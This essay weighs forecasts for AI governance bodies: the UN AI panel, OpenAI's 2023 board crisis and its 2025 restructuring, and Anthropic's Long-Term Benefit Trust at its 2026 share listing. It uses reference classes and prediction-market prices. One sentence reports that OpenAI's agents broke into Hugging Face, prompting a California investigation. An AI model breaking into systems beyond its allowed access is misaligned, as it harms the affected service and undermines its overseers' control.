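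Recent politics doesn't clearly favour either end. In November 2026 a UN committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance, which touched on support for the panel, by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The margin was much narrower than the earlier 117 to 2, but Canada, Australia and New Zealand described their objections as mainly procedural, and the European Union complained that the draft prejudged a separate UN process, so many of the 57 were voting against this text and not against the panel. An earlier sign will come in 2027, when the second UN dialogue on AI meets in New York. Its results feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to the panel, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*.

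Forecasters need a separate question about whether the panel matters, such as whether a major government will cite one of its findings as grounds for a binding rule by 2030. The rate of publication would be a poor measure, since a zombie organization can publish every year. Rivalry with WAICO could strengthen or weaken the panel. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, thinks that if WAICO produced binding rules on AI, the UN could hardly leave it out of its own discussions. That would give AI more weight at the UN, but it might not give the panel more influence.

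Survival data are no use yet for forecasting the Manchester Compact, because governments have not agreed to it. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States, China or Russia could each block the compact or weaken it. Governments have been willing to sign general statements on AI. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed one at Bletchley Park in 2023, but Britain and the United States refused to sign a prominent successor in Paris in February 2025. A forecaster should give a short declaration of principles a much better chance than a compact with independent checks, and any forecasting question about the Manchester Compact needs to specify which of the two would count.

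## OpenAI's nonprofit board: the 2023 dismissal and the later restructuring

A forecast about OpenAI's nonprofit board resolved in five days, whereas forecasts about the UN panel will take years. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which it had the legal right to do. By 22 November it had agreed to take him back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving. OpenAI later tried to remove the nonprofit's control of the company, but dropped the plan under pressure from two state attorneys general. Anyone who had concluded from Altman's return that a nonprofit's legal control is worthless would have been wrong about the restructuring.

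### A company whose investors had no vote

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. By 2019 it needed more money than donors were likely to give, so it created a for-profit subsidiary and capped how much investors could earn from it. The nonprofit's board controlled the whole group through a small company that the nonprofit owned, according to *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, and one of the group's operating agreements advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft invested $13 billion and did not get a seat on the board.

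Six directors held this power in November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman (its president), and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist). The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran Quora; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Sutskever and the three outsiders made a majority.

Before the crisis, people who praised the arrangement pointed to the board's formal powers. *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* (Guest and Meaker, 2023) quotes Altman as saying in June 2023, "The board can fire me, I think that's important." A week before the dismissal, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked a conference whether it would rather get its technology from a nonprofit or from a company controlled by one person, according to The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. He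 was comparing OpenAI with Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg has the deciding vote. During the crisis, Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* made another comparison, with the foundations that own the makers of the Firefox browser and the Signal messaging app.

None of these comparisons provided a probability that a dismissal would hold. Forecasters on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, had been betting since September on whether Altman would keep his job. The market price stayed steady until the day he was fired and then collapsed, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023). Forecasters also knew little about whether a director would use the power to dismiss him. Platformer's Casey Newton had asked Toner about it on stage less than two months before the dismissal and got no answer.

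### Five days of events and prices

Most of the times in this table come from a chronology in *OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend*, by the blogger Zvi. The prices come from two real-money prediction markets, Polymarket and Kalshi. A contract there pays a dollar if an event happens, so its price in cents is about the percent chance traders give that event.

| Eastern time | Event | Price of Altman's return |
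|---|---|---|
| Friday 17 November, 3:28 p.m. | Board dismisses Altman and makes Mira Murati interim chief executive; Brockman resigns hours later | – |
| Saturday 18 November | Press reports that the directors have agreed in principle to resign, then wavered; an 8 p.m. deadline passes | – |
| Sunday 19 November | Altman negotiates at OpenAI's offices; another 8 p.m. deadline passes | Falling on Polymarket |
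| About midnight | Board names Emmett Shear, former head of Twitch, as chief executive | Polymarket 10% |
| Monday 20 November, 2:53 a.m. | Microsoft announces that it is hiring Altman and Brockman | – |
| Monday morning | Sutskever says he regrets his part; 505 of 770 employees threaten to leave for Microsoft | Polymarket as low as 18% by midday |
| Monday afternoon | More than 95% of employees have signed | Polymarket 48–53% |
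| Monday night | Talks on Altman's return continue | Polymarket 55%, Kalshi about 60% |
| Tuesday 21 November | Talks continue | Kalshi peaks at 88%, closes at 76% |
| Tuesday night | OpenAI announces an agreement in principle for Altman to return | – |
| Wednesday 29 November | Altman formally resumes the job | – |

The timing of the 10% price matters because so much happened that night. *OpenAI CEO Drama Makes a Market for Blockchain Betters* (2023), which reported the price, was published by CoinDesk at 7:44 on Monday morning, with no time zone given. If that was Greenwich time, it was 2:44 a.m. in New York, nine minutes before Microsoft's announcement. The article doesn't mention Microsoft's offer, which supports this reading. In that case, traders at 10% knew that the board had chosen a new chief executive but not that the staff could move to Microsoft.

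The platforms' questions also differed. Polymarket's *Sam back as CEO of OpenAI* (2023) paid out if Altman resumed the job by the end of 2023. Kalshi's *OpenAI new CEO by December 2024?* (2023) allowed an extra year, paying out if OpenAI announced him as its next permanent chief executive by the end of 2024. Manifold's question was whether he would be chief executive at the end of 2024, so a return wouldn't count if he had left again by then. Metaculus' *Will Sam Altman return to OpenAI as CEO before 2026?* allowed two more years than Polymarket. Given Kalshi's extra year, its 60% and Polymarket's 55% on Monday night were roughly the same forecast.

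Kalshi wrote afterwards that its traders had been bullish on Altman "from the start". But its market opened at 4:45 on Monday afternoon, after the hours when the board seemed to have won. By then almost the whole staff had signed the letter and Polymarket stood near 50%.

CoinDesk's *Polymarket Traders Betting on Sam Altman's Fate Have Become Bipolar* reported that the price on Altman's return rose from 10% to 55% in a day, or from odds of 1:9 to 11:9. By the rule O = Q × R, traders treated the day's news as about 11 times more likely if Altman was coming back than if he wasn't. They were less sure when he would return. CoinDesk also reported a price of 68% on Shear still being chief executive at the end of Sunday 26 November. Altman could hardly have returned by then without replacing Shear, so the two prices together implied at most a 32% chance that he would return that week and at least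 a 23% chance that he would return in the five weeks after it. He reached an agreement to return about a day after those prices were reported.

A forecast of 10% for something that happens has a Brier score of 0.81, the same score as Citigroup's forecast of a Greek exit. Polymarket's 55% scores 0.20, and Kalshi's last price scores 0.06. But we can't conclude from one event that 10% was a foolish price on Sunday night, and only 225 traders used the Polymarket contract.

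### Four sets of precedents

Someone forecasting Altman's return could have started with earlier cases of chief executives returning to the job. Fortune (2020) reported that researchers at the University of North Carolina had reviewed 6,429 chief executives of large American companies between 1992 and 2017 and found that 167, or 2.6%, returned. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Boomerang CEOs* lists Starbucks, Dell and Twitter among the companies that brought back a former chief executive. Fortune (2023) later counted 35 returns since 2018 among companies in the Russell 3000 share index, or about 0.2% of companies a year.

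The 6,429 include people who retired happily and people who had not yet left, and some of the 167 only shared the job for a while rather than losing it. The return rate for dismissed executives alone could therefore be higher or lower. The deadline matters more. Steve Jobs, the most famous case, spent about twelve years away from Apple, whereas Polymarket's question allowed six weeks. A starting probability below 1% seems fair for a return that fast.

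Nobody appears to have kept a count of boards that faced a staff revolt. In four well-known American cases from before 2023, two of the ousted leaders got their jobs back. The University of Virginia's board forced out its president, Teresa Sullivan, in 2012 and reinstated her 16 days later after protests by professors and students. The supermarket chain Market Basket dismissed Arthur T. Demoulas in 2014, and protests by workers and a customer boycott emptied its shops. He returned about two months later after agreeing to buy out his relatives. Most of the senior editors of *The New Republic* resigned later that year when its owner pushed out the editor, and the writers of the sports site Deadspin resigned in 2019 when its owner fired theirs. Neither editor was reinstated. Laplace's rule gives the next such leader an even chance of reinstatement, but these four cases were chosen because they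 are famous, so they are better treated as analogies than as a sample.

A forecaster who used foundations that control companies as the reference class would have had reason to expect that Altman would not return. A controlling foundation has the votes, and the managers it dismisses normally stay dismissed, though again there is no published count of reversals. But OpenAI was losing money, unlike Carlsberg, the brewer owned by a foundation. It was also about to let employees and others sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt.

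If the reference class is start-ups that depend on one investor, the natural forecast is that the investor gets its way. *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup* (Oreskovic, 2023) relayed a Forbes report that investors planned to join Microsoft in threatening to sue and to withhold computing power. Microsoft's own aims were less clear. Fortune (2023) reported that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, demanded changes to OpenAI's governance, but he also hired Altman and said he looked forward to working with Shear. Microsoft could have benefited from either result.

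The forecasts in this table are rough judgments, apart from the even chance that Laplace's rule gives.

| Reference class | Base rate | Chance of Altman's return by the end of 2023 | Feature it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning chief executives | 2.6%, over any length of time | Under 1% | The rarity of returns |
| Boards facing a staff revolt | 2 of 4 famous cases | About 50% | The staff's ability to leave |
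| Foundations that control companies | No count | A few per cent | Formal authority |
| Start-ups dependent on one investor | No count | Unclear, though the board probably loses | Money and computing power |

### Why the board lost

The board kept its formal authority throughout. It let two deadlines pass, replaced Murati when she sided with Altman, and appointed its own choice of chief executive. It lost because the staff could leave together. Microsoft had promised every OpenAI employee a job, so nobody who signed the letter risked unemployment or had to wait and see who else would go. Fortune (2023) quoted the columnist Matt Levine, who accepted that the directors could legally keep running OpenAI forever but asked what the point would be if everyone had quit.

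His argument better supports a forecast that the board would lose than one that Altman would return. The staff could have carried out their threat, leaving the directors in charge of an empty company and Altman at Microsoft. That may be why Polymarket's price was as low as 18% on Monday, hours after Microsoft's offer and with the revolt well under way. A forecaster who had identified the decisive feature could therefore still have got the question wrong.

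Legal control also gave the directors some leverage in the negotiation. The letter had demanded that every director resign, but D'Angelo stayed. The other members of the new board were Bret Taylor, a former co-head of Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers, according to OpenAI's announcement (quoted in Willison, 2023). Altman and Brockman, both former directors, were not on it. Astral Codex Ten suggested that, despite their public defeat, the directors may have prevented Altman from taking over the board.

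The board also made avoidable mistakes. It never explained the dismissal beyond saying that Altman had not been "consistently candid", and according to Zvi's *OpenAI #12*, it had been counting on Murati, whose name came first on the letter. In Platformer's view, the board could not have beaten Altman even if it had communicated well. The philosopher Toby Ord said in Guest and Meaker's article that it turned out the board couldn't fire him. Both may be right about that board and that chief executive, but the case doesn't show whether a board with a public case and a willing successor would also fail.

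### Which class could someone have chosen at the time?

Staff revolts look like the obvious reference class only in hindsight, because no revolt had begun on the Friday afternoon when the board dismissed Altman. The reference classes available then were returning executives and controlling foundations, and both suggested a low probability that he would return. On Saturday the blog beza1e1 summarised prediction markets on whether he would be back within a year as "Probably not". Analytics India Magazine called his return unlikely. Two months later, Altman said he hadn't expected to return when the board dismissed him, according to Fortune (2024).

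By Saturday night, though, the press was reporting that the deadline that day was meant to avert mass resignations. A forecaster could have added staff revolts as a reference class then, a day before the price reached 10%. Weighting that class and returning executives equally gives a forecast of about 25%, which would have scored 0.56. That is still poor, but it is better than 0.81, and a forecaster could have made that forecast without knowing about Microsoft's offer.

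Staff who can leave do not always win. At *The New Republic* and Deadspin, the staff left and the owner carried on without them. OpenAI's researchers were harder to replace than journalists, and a rich company had offered to take all of them at once. These differences may explain the different outcome, but anyone can find some difference between two winners and two losers once the results are known. The explanation needs to be tested on a case that played no part in forming it, and OpenAI soon provided one.

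### The plan to end nonprofit control

According to The Markup (2025), Reuters reported in September 2024 that OpenAI would move control of its main business from the nonprofit to a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would have survived as a charity with a stake in the company. Altman had wanted this separation, and it would have suited investors, because a board with no investors on it had dismissed him the year before. If money and staff always prevailed over legal authority, the plan would have gone through.

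On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control and that the for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation underneath it. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) described this as getting Altman only partway to his goal. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits "engagement and prompting" by the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Attorneys general are likely to credit themselves in their own press releases, but these officials did have strong leverage, because Delaware's attorney general legally represents a charity's beneficiaries and OpenAI's charity is meant to benefit all of humanity.

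The threat of staff leaving gave OpenAI no leverage over the state officials reviewing its restructuring, because they, unlike the board, were not responsible for a company that a walkout could ruin. OpenAI also needed their consent more than they needed its goodwill, because few investors would want shares that a court might later rule belonged to a charity. Formal authority had failed in 2023, when four directors with no allies used it, but it worked in 2025 because the officials using it did not depend on the company.

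### Hospitals and health insurers

The plan also belonged to a reference class with a long record, nonprofits that become for-profit. Hundreds of American nonprofit hospitals have done this, usually when a company buys the hospital and the proceeds endow a new charitable foundation. Several nonprofit health insurers in the Blue Cross and Blue Shield association also tried to convert, and their cases are closer to OpenAI's because of the sums involved and the resistance they met.

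| Insurer | What happened to the plan |
|---|---|
| Blue Cross of California | Converted in the 1990s; regulators made it give more than $3 billion to two new foundations |
| Empire, New York | Converted in 2002, after the legislature had claimed most of the proceeds for the state |
| CareFirst, Maryland | The state's insurance commissioner refused in 2003 |
| Blue Cross and Blue Shield of North Carolina | Withdrew its plan in 2003 |
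| Premera, Washington | The state's insurance commissioner refused in 2004 |

None of the five got the deal it first proposed. By Laplace's rule, the next plan would have a 1 in 7 chance (14%) of going through unchanged. The true figure is probably higher, because people remember the disputes and forget the conversions that nobody opposed. Still, a forecaster could have used this class in September 2024, before anyone knew the outcome, and would have been right to expect the attorneys general to rewrite the plan. Critics were already objecting that OpenAI was turning charitable assets to private profit, the same complaint the insurers had faced.

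The class was less useful for forecasting what would replace the plan. Three of the insurers stayed as they were, and the two that converted left behind charities with money but no lasting say over the business. OpenAI's nonprofit ended up with both a very large endowment and voting control, a combination found in none of the five cases. Its new position is closer to that of the Carlsberg Foundation, which controls its company with a minority of the shares. Controlling foundations describe this settlement well, although they were a poor guide to Altman's return two years earlier.

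### What the settlement gave the nonprofit

The attorneys general finished their reviews in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, a stake worth $130 billion at the time, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the foundation holds Class N shares, which carry the sole power to appoint the company's directors. The memorandum requires those directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. It also allows a safety committee of the foundation's own board to halt the release of a model.

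However, the same agreement lets the foundation's board give up the Class N shares. The board must tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before consenting to a change of control or to any loss of its right to appoint directors, but the agreement does not require the attorney general's approval. The agreement also describes only the foundation's power to appoint directors as "sole". The foundation can remove directors too, and *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* summarises the agreement as giving it sole authority over both.

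People who agree on all of this can still disagree about whether nonprofit control ended. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, which urged the officials to reject the revised plan, argued that OpenAI had been functioning as a for-profit company since at least November 2023. Forecasters on Metaculus applied a formal test, whether the nonprofit board would cease to govern OpenAI's commercial operations before 2026. They gave this a 2.5% chance in November 2025, when the site listed the question beside an older one from quinoa (2024), *How many people will step down of OpenAI's Executives or Board*. By then the settlement was public and less than two months of the year remained, so a low forecast was easy to make. A forecast from early 2025, when the original plan was still under consideration, would be a much better test of a forecaster's choice of reference class.

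### The first year under the new structure

Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, had sued over its turn towards profit. The case went to trial in spring 2026. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that a nine-person advisory jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late, and that the judge accepted the finding on 18 May. The verdict removed an obstacle to a public sale of shares, according to Fortune (2026). The verdict is weak evidence about the restructuring, because the jury decided only whether he had sued in time. Musk announced an appeal, The Decoder (2026) reported, but the judge had already said there was substantial evidence for the jury's finding.

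The trial brought out evidence about conflicts of interest, and a coalition of critics asked California to revisit its agreement, according to the Economic Security Project. *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile review from October 2026, lists some of these conflicts, including a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all held shares. Its main criticism is that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to control. The two exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for having a second director who was not on the company's board.

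Whether even this small requirement is met depends on its wording. Delaware required at least two directors who do not serve on the company's board, and Christiano's appointment clearly satisfies that. California's text requires one "current" director besides Kolter. If "current" meant someone already on the board in October 2025, a newcomer like Christiano would not count. The *Report Card* counts him, but a forecasting question would have to specify in advance whether newcomers qualify.

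California has continued to scrutinize OpenAI since the agreement. The attorney general's office announced an investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. The foundation has become the largest charity in the United States, with $167 billion in assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

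The foundation's formal control will probably last. Its directors would gain little by giving up the Class N shares, since most of them already run the company's board, and trying would provoke two attorneys general. A 95% chance that the foundation still holds the shares at the end of 2028 seems reasonable. The overlap between the boards also makes the foundation much less likely to use its votes against the company's managers. A better question for forecasting such opposition is whether, by the same date, the safety committee will have publicly blocked a release that the managers wanted. The question should exclude releases that the company cancels itself, because they don't show whether the committee could have stopped them.

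## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the company's share sale

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 (Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026), so the Long-Term Benefit Trust now elects most of the directors of a listed company. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Anthropic offered the shares at $83 each, and they first traded at $111.50 (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026).

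The sale also made the trust's rules public. On 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust as opaque and its terms as undisclosed. Four days later, Anthropic filed its registration statement (S-1) with the American securities regulator and attached the trust agreement. Until then, anyone forecasting the trust's future had to guess at the rules for overriding it.

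### How the trust works

Most trusts look after property for particular people. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who helped design Anthropic's trust, describe it as a *purpose trust*, which pursues an aim instead. Its aim is the same as Anthropic's stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

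Only shareholders can elect, remove or sue the directors of a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives this as the reason for creating a shareholder with no stake in profits. That shareholder is the trust, whose single Class T share lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The trust has no vote on general shareholder business. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that, according to the S-1, the trust also has no authority over daily management or strategy.

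Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors to one-year terms, after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. The only original trustee still serving is the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, head of the research institute CNAS; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in July; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who joined in October.

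The fifth seat became vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Critics can reasonably worry that trustees who might want a job at the company will avoid opposing its managers. There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected anything Cuéllar did as a trustee.

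The trust elects four of the seven directors. In early October, three of those seats belonged to Reed Hastings of Netflix, former White House official Chris Liddell, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong writer loops (2026), reports that the fourth had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The other three directors were Dario Amodei (the chief executive), his sister Daniela Amodei (the president) and an investors' representative. Each group therefore had three votes, and the company's charter at the time let Dario Amodei break a tie. By leaving one seat empty, the trust had given up its majority in any vote that divided the two groups.

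### What the registration statement revealed

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% together | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
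| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters, including directors the trust does not elect | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| T | The trust | Elects a majority of directors | No |

(Anthropic's Class N shares are unlike OpenAI's, which appoint the directors.)

The founders and the trust now choose the whole board between them, though the founders' Class F share does not reduce the number of directors the trust elects. Public shareholders can decide a vote only if the founders fail to reach a majority, in which case the founders' votes follow the public's, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

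Class T has no expiry date, but Class F lapses once the founders' holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. Suppose each founder has a 5% chance of leaving each year, independently of the others. The chance that founder control ends is then about 10% within ten years and about 50% within 20. If the yearly chance of leaving is 10%, the ten-year figure rises to 54%. All seven founders attended the first day of trading, more than five years after they started the company, which suggests a low rate of departure. But founders often leave together after a quarrel, so the true risk may be higher than these estimates.

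After Class F lapses, the board will divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). This makes a hostile takeover harder, because a buyer cannot replace every director at once.

The rules for overriding the trust matter more to its future. In 2023 Morley and colleagues described a "failsafe" that lets a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filed terms that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to defeat their board in 2023, but Anthropic employees who side with the founders have a legal way to get the same result.

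Insiders also hold most of the power to enforce the trust agreement. The trustees, the company and the founders' holding company can each enforce it. Sharma (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that outside shareholders can do so only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. Even if half of Anthropic's shares carried no vote, such a stake would have cost about $75 billion at the offering price. Sharma mentions no public official who can enforce the agreement, whereas two attorneys general protected the nonprofit's control of OpenAI in 2025.

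### Powerless, decisive or slow?

The best-known sceptical forecast is the forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before the terms were public. It argued that nobody could judge the trust without knowing how large a supermajority could override it, and that a few investors might be able to assemble one. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, June 2026) makes a similar claim in its title.

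The sceptics were right that the override mattered, but it now looks less useful to outside investors than they feared. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, and Amazon has agreed to cap its stake at 12% (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The founders and employees are best placed to overrule the trust, so a forecaster worried about pressure for profit should ask whether they will keep resisting it. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but employees whose savings are in Anthropic stock may be less willing to accept a delay that lowers its price.

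At the other extreme, WJLTA's *The LLM Public Offering* (2026) said the trust gives outside directors a veto over decisions that conflict with the safety mission. The trust has no such general veto. The directors it appoints can outvote the others when all four of their seats are filled, and the trust can remove them if they don't act, but it can't vote on the decisions itself.

Anthropic's safety policy contains one exception. The chief executive and another company officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other companies' models, both the board and the trust must approve the assessment, according to Sharma. This gives the trust real power, though Anthropic can rewrite the policy. The newsletter article *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that in February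 2026 Anthropic removed its earlier commitment to pause development, and argues that the company weakened its promises as its value rose. The trustees do not appear to have objected in public.

Anthropic predicted that the trust would gain power slowly. In 2023 it called the arrangement an experiment and promised the trust a majority of the board within four years. Narasimhan's appointment in April 2026 gave the trust's directors four of the seven seats, about a year ahead of that deadline, but Kreps left the next month. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but describes it as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The current trustees' careers support that description, since none of the four has a background in AI safety comparable to that of Paul Christiano, one of the original five.

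So far, "slow" fits the record best. The trust has elected directors, replaced its own members, and written a closing commentary for Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). It has also survived the share sale, an outcome that was in doubt until October. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) had listed the trust's status and founder control as "binary unknowns". But there is no publicly known case of the trust overruling the managers or anyone overruling the trust, so neither "powerless" nor "decisive" has been tested.

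Defenders would reply that a successful trust should look like this. Anthropic said from the start that it did not expect the trust to intervene in ordinary business, and directors who know the trustees can remove them may avoid decisions the trustees would oppose. This is plausible, but a powerless trust would look the same.

### Founders and newspaper families

Because founders hold 50.1% of the general votes, many commentators compare Anthropic with Meta and other technology companies whose founders kept control after selling shares. These companies form the largest available reference class. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about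 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points.

These figures suggest that investors will tolerate founder control, and the jump in Anthropic's price when trading opened suggests that they will tolerate a public mission too. But Ritter measured returns, not whether the founders kept their promises. Google put "Don't Be Evil" in its prospectus in 2004, and critics accuse it of abandoning the motto, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Judging by this reference class, Anthropic's founders will usually get what they want, and the trust will matter most if they disagree with each other or leave.

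The New York Times Company is a closer match for the trust's share of board seats. A family trust holds nearly all of a special class of stock that elects about 70% of the directors, although outside investors own most of the company. The family has controlled the newspaper since 1896. Three other families gave up control of their newspapers. The Chandlers gave up the Los Angeles Times in 2000, the Bancrofts sold the owner of The Wall Street Journal in 2007, and the Grahams sold The Washington Post in 2013. With one of the four families still in control, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 3 chance of keeping control, but these cases are too few and too well known to count as a sample.

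Why the families sold matters more than how many did. Murdoch offered the Bancrofts about two-thirds more than the market price, and enough of them wanted the money. Anthropic's trustees would receive nothing from a sale, so the most common way newspaper families lose control doesn't apply to them. But they also lack a family's reasons to keep control, since none of them has a name or an inheritance tied to the company.

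### Foundations and other public benefit corporations

Foundation-owned companies have the most encouraging record. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), by Steen Thomsen and colleagues, found that Danish companies owned by foundations survived longer than others, replaced their managers less often and borrowed less. Founders may have given their healthiest companies to foundations, so foundation ownership may not explain all of the difference. Still, this is the only one of the reference classes with a comparison group for survival.

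Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company, shows that a foundation can also use its power. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has about three-quarters of the votes with just over a quarter of the shares. In October 2025, after the company had lost ground in weight-loss drugs, the foundation insisted on a larger change to the board than the directors wanted, and the chair and six other directors left. This is good evidence that legal control can prevail over a board, but weak evidence that a trust would stop a company from making money, because the foundation acted when the company was doing badly commercially and its grants depend on the company's profits.

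Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* classes Anthropic as a "socially oriented" company, whose business is itself supposed to serve the mission, and OpenAI as mainly an "income-generating" one, whose profits can pay for charity. Novo Nordisk's relationship with its foundation is closer to the second kind. Anthropic has since added its own charitable fund with 5% of its shares (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). But the company owns the fund, and the fund's shares have no votes, so the fund cannot control Anthropic the way a Danish foundation controls its company.

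Other listed public benefit corporations include the eyewear seller Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva, all much smaller than Anthropic. They show that a public benefit corporation can list on a stock market, but none has a trust comparable to Anthropic's. A company whose purpose is something like selling glasses responsibly also rarely has to withhold its best product to fulfil that purpose. ABC News quotes the Cornell professor Sarah Kreps as saying that the real test will come if the public benefit "becomes costly".

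### Bodies that tried to protect a mission

Gioino reports on a Harvard Law paper that identifies only three companies with a "mission guardian" able to override investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the company's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling in Israeli settlements. Unilever then sold the Israeli business to a local company that kept selling there, and the board failed to stop the sale in court. OpenAI's board also lost a confrontation, in 2023.

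A slightly broader class would include two newspapers. When Rupert Murdoch bought The Times of London in 1981, he accepted independent directors whose consent he needed to dismiss the editor. He agreed to a similar arrangement at The Wall Street Journal in 2007, with a special committee. Both editors resigned under pressure within about a year of the purchase, so he never had to ask for formal consent.

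With the newspapers included, the guardians lost all four confrontations, and Laplace's rule gives the next guardian a 1 in 6 chance of winning. That is probably too low for Anthropic's trust. People remember these cases because they ended in public defeat, and none of the guardians could elect a majority of the parent company's board except OpenAI's directors, who had full legal control but no allies.

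The newspaper cases also suggest how Anthropic's managers could avoid needing the trust's approval. They need it for a risk assessment only if the assessment relies heavily on a comparison with other companies' models, so they could make a different argument instead. Similarly, a newspaper owner can force an editor out without dismissing them by making the job unbearable.

### The forecast depends on the question

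| Comparison class | Will the trust keep its legal powers? | Will it elect independent directors? | Will it block a profitable release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder-controlled companies | Yes, while the founders want it | Little evidence | Only if the founders accept it |
| Newspaper families | Until a tempting offer arrives | Yes, though relatives often sit on the board | Little evidence |
| Foundation-owned companies | Very probably | Yes | No published count |
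| Public benefit corporations | The company's legal form probably lasts | No evidence | No well-known case |
| Mission guardians | Often, even after a defeat | Mixed | Probably not |

Foundations are the best reference class for forecasting whether the trust will survive. The trust's own record is already a better guide to its director elections than any of the comparisons. Four directors have come from outside the company's management, although they have mostly been experienced executives, not safety specialists. The only relevant class for forecasting whether the trust would block a release has a handful of members, and none of their disputes concerned a dangerous product.

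Anthropic showed that it will turn down some revenue when it accepted a standoff with the Pentagon in early 2026 to keep its limits on military uses of its models. But its managers took that position, so it is evidence that the founders are willing to give up revenue, and little evidence of whether the trustees would make them do so.

### Questions with a deadline

**On 31 December 2028, will the trust still have the right to elect a majority of Anthropic's authorised directors?** Foundations rarely lose control of their companies, and Anthropic has just described the trust to new shareholders as a central part of its governance. The founders and employees could still remove this right, so a 2% to 3% chance per year of the trust losing it seems reasonable. That gives about a 95% chance that the trust keeps it.

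**Will directors elected by the trust hold at least four of the seven board seats on 31 December 2027?** If the board changes size, the question should require a majority of all authorised seats. Company filings would settle the answer. The trust's legal powers suggest near-certainty, but it left a seat empty for at least four months in 2026, so 80% is a better forecast.

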